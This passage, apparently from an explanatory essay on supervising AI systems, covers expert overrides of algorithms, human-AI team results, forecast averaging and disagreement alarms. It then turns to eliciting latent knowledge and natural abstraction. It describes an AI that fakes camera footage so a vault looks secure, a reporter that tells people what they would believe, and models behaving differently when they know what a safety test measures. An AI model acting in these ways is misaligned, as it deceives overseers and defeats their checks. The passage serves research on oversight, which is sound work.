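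Reducing b may be easier than estimating it. If the learned model loses 6 a month after a shift and nobody notices for three months, b is 18. If monitoring detects the problem after one month, b falls to 6 and the limit rises to 25%. The experts' model therefore has some value as a backup, even if overseers rely only on the learned model in ordinary conditions.

The rule also treats a certain loss of 1 as equal to a 1% chance of losing 100. An overseer may reasonably be more cautious when the larger loss would be irreversible.

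### When experts overrule a formula

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overruling a statistical forecast. An equation based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most data, but anyone who hears the news should ignore the forecast.

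Experts, however, find "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula, too often. For a yes-or-no forecast, overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks. If the formula is right 80% of the time overall, those cases have to be very unlike the rest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and experts in only 6–16%. According to *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), planners' manual adjustments to business forecasts can likewise add bias and overreaction, although planners sometimes know about a promotion or a competitor's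 plans that the data don't show.

Bail decisions show how much experts can differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. Misconduct can be observed only among defendants the judge released, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

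*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rate. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent felony, the weaker judges became less likely to release defendants in unrelated cases, by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges didn't react this way, and in a survey they put more emphasis on facts that the algorithm ignored, such as drug problems and the ability to pay bail.

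The two groups had similar years of experience, so seniority is a poor guide to who should be allowed to overrule. An organization would do better to record every override and the reason for it, then check later who was right.

### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, where g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates the results by whether the human or the AI was better alone. The combination gained 0.46 in g over the human alone when the human was better, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

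Most of those systems predate generative AI, but newer studies give similar results. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of 420 papers in which AI agents find and read the studies. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments. The benchmark is also demanding, because an overseer has to choose between the human and the AI before knowing which will do better. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is only a correlation.

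Combinations disappoint partly because people follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, with a smaller drop among the more experienced. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that financial analysts made less accurate forecasts after they adopted AI.

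The evidence so far on whether people will catch the AI's mistakes after a shift is discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2021 study of three difficult tasks with examples unlike the training data, in which teams of people and AI did no better than the AI alone.

### Which disagreements are worth reviewing?

An auditor can test whether experts are using information that a model lacks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares cases with the same recorded features. If the experts' predictions still track the outcomes among these cases, the experts probably have such information.

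Shah and colleagues point out that this extra knowledge may have no effect on the decision. In the first example above, the limit was 10%. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a shift at 8%, so relying on the learned model has an expected benefit of 0.4. An expert's upcoming report is equally likely to raise the estimate to 13% or lower it to 3%. At 3%, the overseer would still rely on the model. At 13%, the overseer would switch and avoid an expected loss of 0.6. The report is therefore worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. If it could only move the estimate to 7% or 9%, it would be worth nothing, because the overseer would rely on the model either way.

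Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions. When false alarms and missed diagnoses were weighted equally, the radiologists who added most to the model's predictions also tended to improve decisions most, with an average correlation of 0.48. When false alarms were given five times the weight, the model's predicted probability had to exceed 83% to justify acting. At that threshold, only 7 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs included any case where the radiologist's opinion would change the decision. Even in the 10% of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the opinion made no difference 97% of the time. The study took the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, so it can't show how often all five were wrong.

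An overseer with little time should therefore start with the disagreements that could change the decision, which are not necessarily the largest. The limit depends on b, so a higher estimate of b changes which disagreements could do so.

### Averaging the two forecasts

Instead of choosing, an overseer can average the two forecasts. If both have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, and neither is biased, the average has an error variance of

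σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two equally accurate estimates halves the error variance if their errors are unrelated, but removes only 5% of it if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. A learned model and an expert model may be a good pair to average because their errors probably have different causes.

The gain from averaging can disappear if one forecaster is much worse. When their errors are unrelated, a simple average beats the better forecaster only if the worse one has less than three times its error variance. For example, if the variances are 1 and 4, the simple average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone. Giving the better forecaster 80% of the weight lowers that to 0.8, but choosing the weights requires a reliable record for both.

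Experiments with AI forecasters fit this arithmetic. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading language models make highly correlated predictions on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, so adding another similar model helps little. The best groups combined models that were accurate but made different errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others.

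Averaging a person's forecasts with a model's doesn't always improve on the model alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a competition to predict how new ventures would perform, the best model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Averaging them with the best human expert's forecasts lowered the correlation to 0.67. Combining the two best models raised it to 0.77, but that gain was not statistically significant.

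Some forecasts shouldn't be averaged. If the right dose of a drug is 10 mg under one diagnosis and 30 mg under another, 20 mg may be wrong under both. The average also hides the disagreement between the two models, which may be the most useful information they provide.

### Disagreement as an alarm

An overseer can run both models on every case and record how often they differ by more than a fixed amount. Suppose they normally differ that much in about 10 of 1,000 cases a month, and one month they do so in 40. If the cases are independent, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. Something about the cases or the models has probably changed, and the overseer can start looking for the cause before any outcomes are known.

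The alarm doesn't show which model is wrong. A learned model may disagree with the experts because it has found a new pattern that they haven't noticed. The alarm also fails if both models make the same mistake, for example because both rely on the same faulty sensor. A month without alarms is therefore weaker evidence that both models are right than a month with alarms is that at least one is wrong.

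### How far does the comparison with markets hold?

Markets produce thousands of new public stock returns every month, so Gu could retest the forecasting networks on data from 2017–2020. An overseer of AI may see few outcomes, or none for the cases that matter most. If a system handles n independent cases without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 such cases, the system could still fail once in 100. For the chemical plant in the table, it would take about 3,000 years without a shift to show from experience alone that the yearly chance of one is below 0.1%.

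Some outcomes stay hidden however long the overseer waits. A court never learns whether a detained defendant would have offended, and a company that blocks an AI agent's action may never learn whether it would have caused harm. Investors, however, see a stock's return whether or not they bought it.

But markets also have much weaker signals than most AI tasks. The best autoencoder in Gu and colleagues' test predicted about half a percent of the variation in monthly returns, while the orbit network had an R² above 0.9999. A constraint from economic theory helped with noisy stock returns, but such constraints may help less when the signal is strong. The greater danger then is a shortcut that works almost perfectly until conditions change.

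Competition also makes markets different from medicine. Trading can erode a stock pattern once investors know about it, but a sign of knee pain doesn't weaken when radiologists learn about it. The decay of published stock predictors is therefore a poor estimate of how fast a medical feature would decay. It may be a better guide for fraud detection, where criminals adapt to whatever the bank checks. As the Lucas critique would suggest, an audit's test score can also stop predicting how a system behaves elsewhere if developers adjust the system until it passes.

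Tests also predict a model's behavior in real use less well when the model suspects that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six OpenAI models did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did.

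Finally, an investor can spread money over thousands of small positions, so one bad forecast costs little, but a single error by an AI system may be large and irreversible. For all these reasons, finance researchers' methods, such as freezing a model and comparing it with a trivial baseline, apply to AI better than their numerical results do.

### Why good prediction doesn't settle supervision

A factor model of stock returns only has to predict. An overseer of an AI system often also wants to ask it questions, and the system can give answers that look right to people but aren't true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the task of getting the true answers ELK.

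They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, but people watching the video would see only a safe diamond.

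The obvious solution is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the right answers for simple cases in which they can tell what happened. But at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly:

- A direct translator reads the predictor's internal variables and converts them into the human concept of where the diamond is.
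- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

Suppose people judge all 1,000 training cases correctly, so both reporters score 100%. In a later case with tampering that nobody could detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If people had misjudged a few training cases, the simulator would score higher than the translator, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

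The problem resembles rotation because two internal accounts fit the data equally well. But rotated factors make the same predictions every month, while the two reporters give opposite answers in the case the overseer cares about.

### Attempts to get the direct translator

One proposal is to include cases where people would be fooled but the truth is known. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that observers miss, and label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the observers would get these cases wrong. An auditor can test a probe the same way, on examples where the usual human label is wrong. But the method covers only tricks that people can invent. A reporter that imitates a very careful person would pass every such test and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

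Another proposal is to favour simple reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. This works if the dictionary is short, but if the predictor tracks individual atoms, the entry for "diamond" could be longer than the whole model of human reasoning. Penalizing slow reporters has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

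An overseer could also look for inconsistencies in the reporter's answers. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case reveals that it is a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues reply that a more capable bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

They judge each proposal by the worst case, so one conceivable failure is enough to reject it. Their counterexamples therefore show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction to the problem by the research group EleutherAI, notes that the most common way to find out what a model has encoded is still some version of asking it.

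### Ontology identification

The main difficulty is finding how the variables in an AI's model correspond to the concepts in a person's. Christiano and colleagues call this problem "ontology identification".

Sometimes the correspondence is simple. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The predictor might instead have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A short program can search the points for the diamond and choose the matching human answer.

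At other times there may be no simple rule. For example, the AI might predict a society's behaviour from patterns, without modelling individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general versions of ours. Concept frustration, in which a hidden concept makes the experts' own concepts seem to conflict, would be a mild case.

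Even these researchers wrote in 2021 that this problem might be 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%.

### Will an AI's concepts match ours?

If AI systems and people tend to arrive at the same concepts, the dictionary should be easier to find. John Wentworth has argued that they may, an idea he calls natural abstraction. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept can be recovered from another's.

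Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once Alice knows Λ, one observation gives her no further information about the other. The second condition, redundancy, is that she can work out Λ from either observation alone. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature satisfies both conditions for two chunks that are far apart. Alice can measure the temperature with a thermometer in either chunk, and once she knows it, she can't learn anything more about the movements of molecules in one chunk by observing those in the other.

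If Λ is natural, any latent variable that Bob uses to explain the link between the observations determines Λ. Alice can read Λ from either observation, so Λ is part of what the observations share, and everything they share must pass through Bob's variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that without further assumptions only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's concept has to be readable from each.

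To apply the argument to finance, suppose an analyst splits the stock market at random into two halves. The average return of either half is very close to the return of the whole market, so the analyst can estimate the market factor from either one. Any group of learned factors that accounts for all the shared movement between the halves must therefore nearly determine the market factor, however strange the individual factors look. The market factor on its own isn't a natural latent, because energy companies in both halves still move together after the analyst controls for it.

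The theorem has important limits for an overseer. It guarantees that Alice can recover her concept from Bob's, but Bob's may contain much more. It shows that a translation exists, but not that the translation is short or that anyone can find it, so the long-dictionary problem remains. Natural latents also don't always exist. Undetectable tampering is a difficult case because people can't tell from any of the camera images that it happened.

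Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects much less agreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth names natural abstraction as the main source of their differences. He says Yudkowsky expects an AI's internal concepts to be alien by default, leaving people no reliable way to direct the system toward what they care about. Wentworth thinks natural abstraction mostly holds, but says he would share much of Yudkowsky's pessimism if it failed badly.

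The evidence is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people understand one another, that babies learn words from a few examples, and that researchers find many human concepts in neural networks. They also cite the similarity that Huh and colleagues reported between networks, though part of it later turned out to come from the models' size. But two orbit networks trained on the same planets represented different variables depending on how many past positions they received.

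The answer may depend on the type of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that more advanced systems are unlikely to replace everyday concepts such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Divergence is more likely for theoretical concepts, which physicists themselves keep replacing, and for concepts that a system invents for a special task. AlphaZero fits this pattern, since its activations contain many familiar chess ideas and some that grandmasters had to study.

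If that is right, an overseer may be able to ask whether the diamond is still in the vault without understanding the physics of the theft. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on everyday questions like this one, but they still want a reporter that answers them correctly when the camera is wrong.
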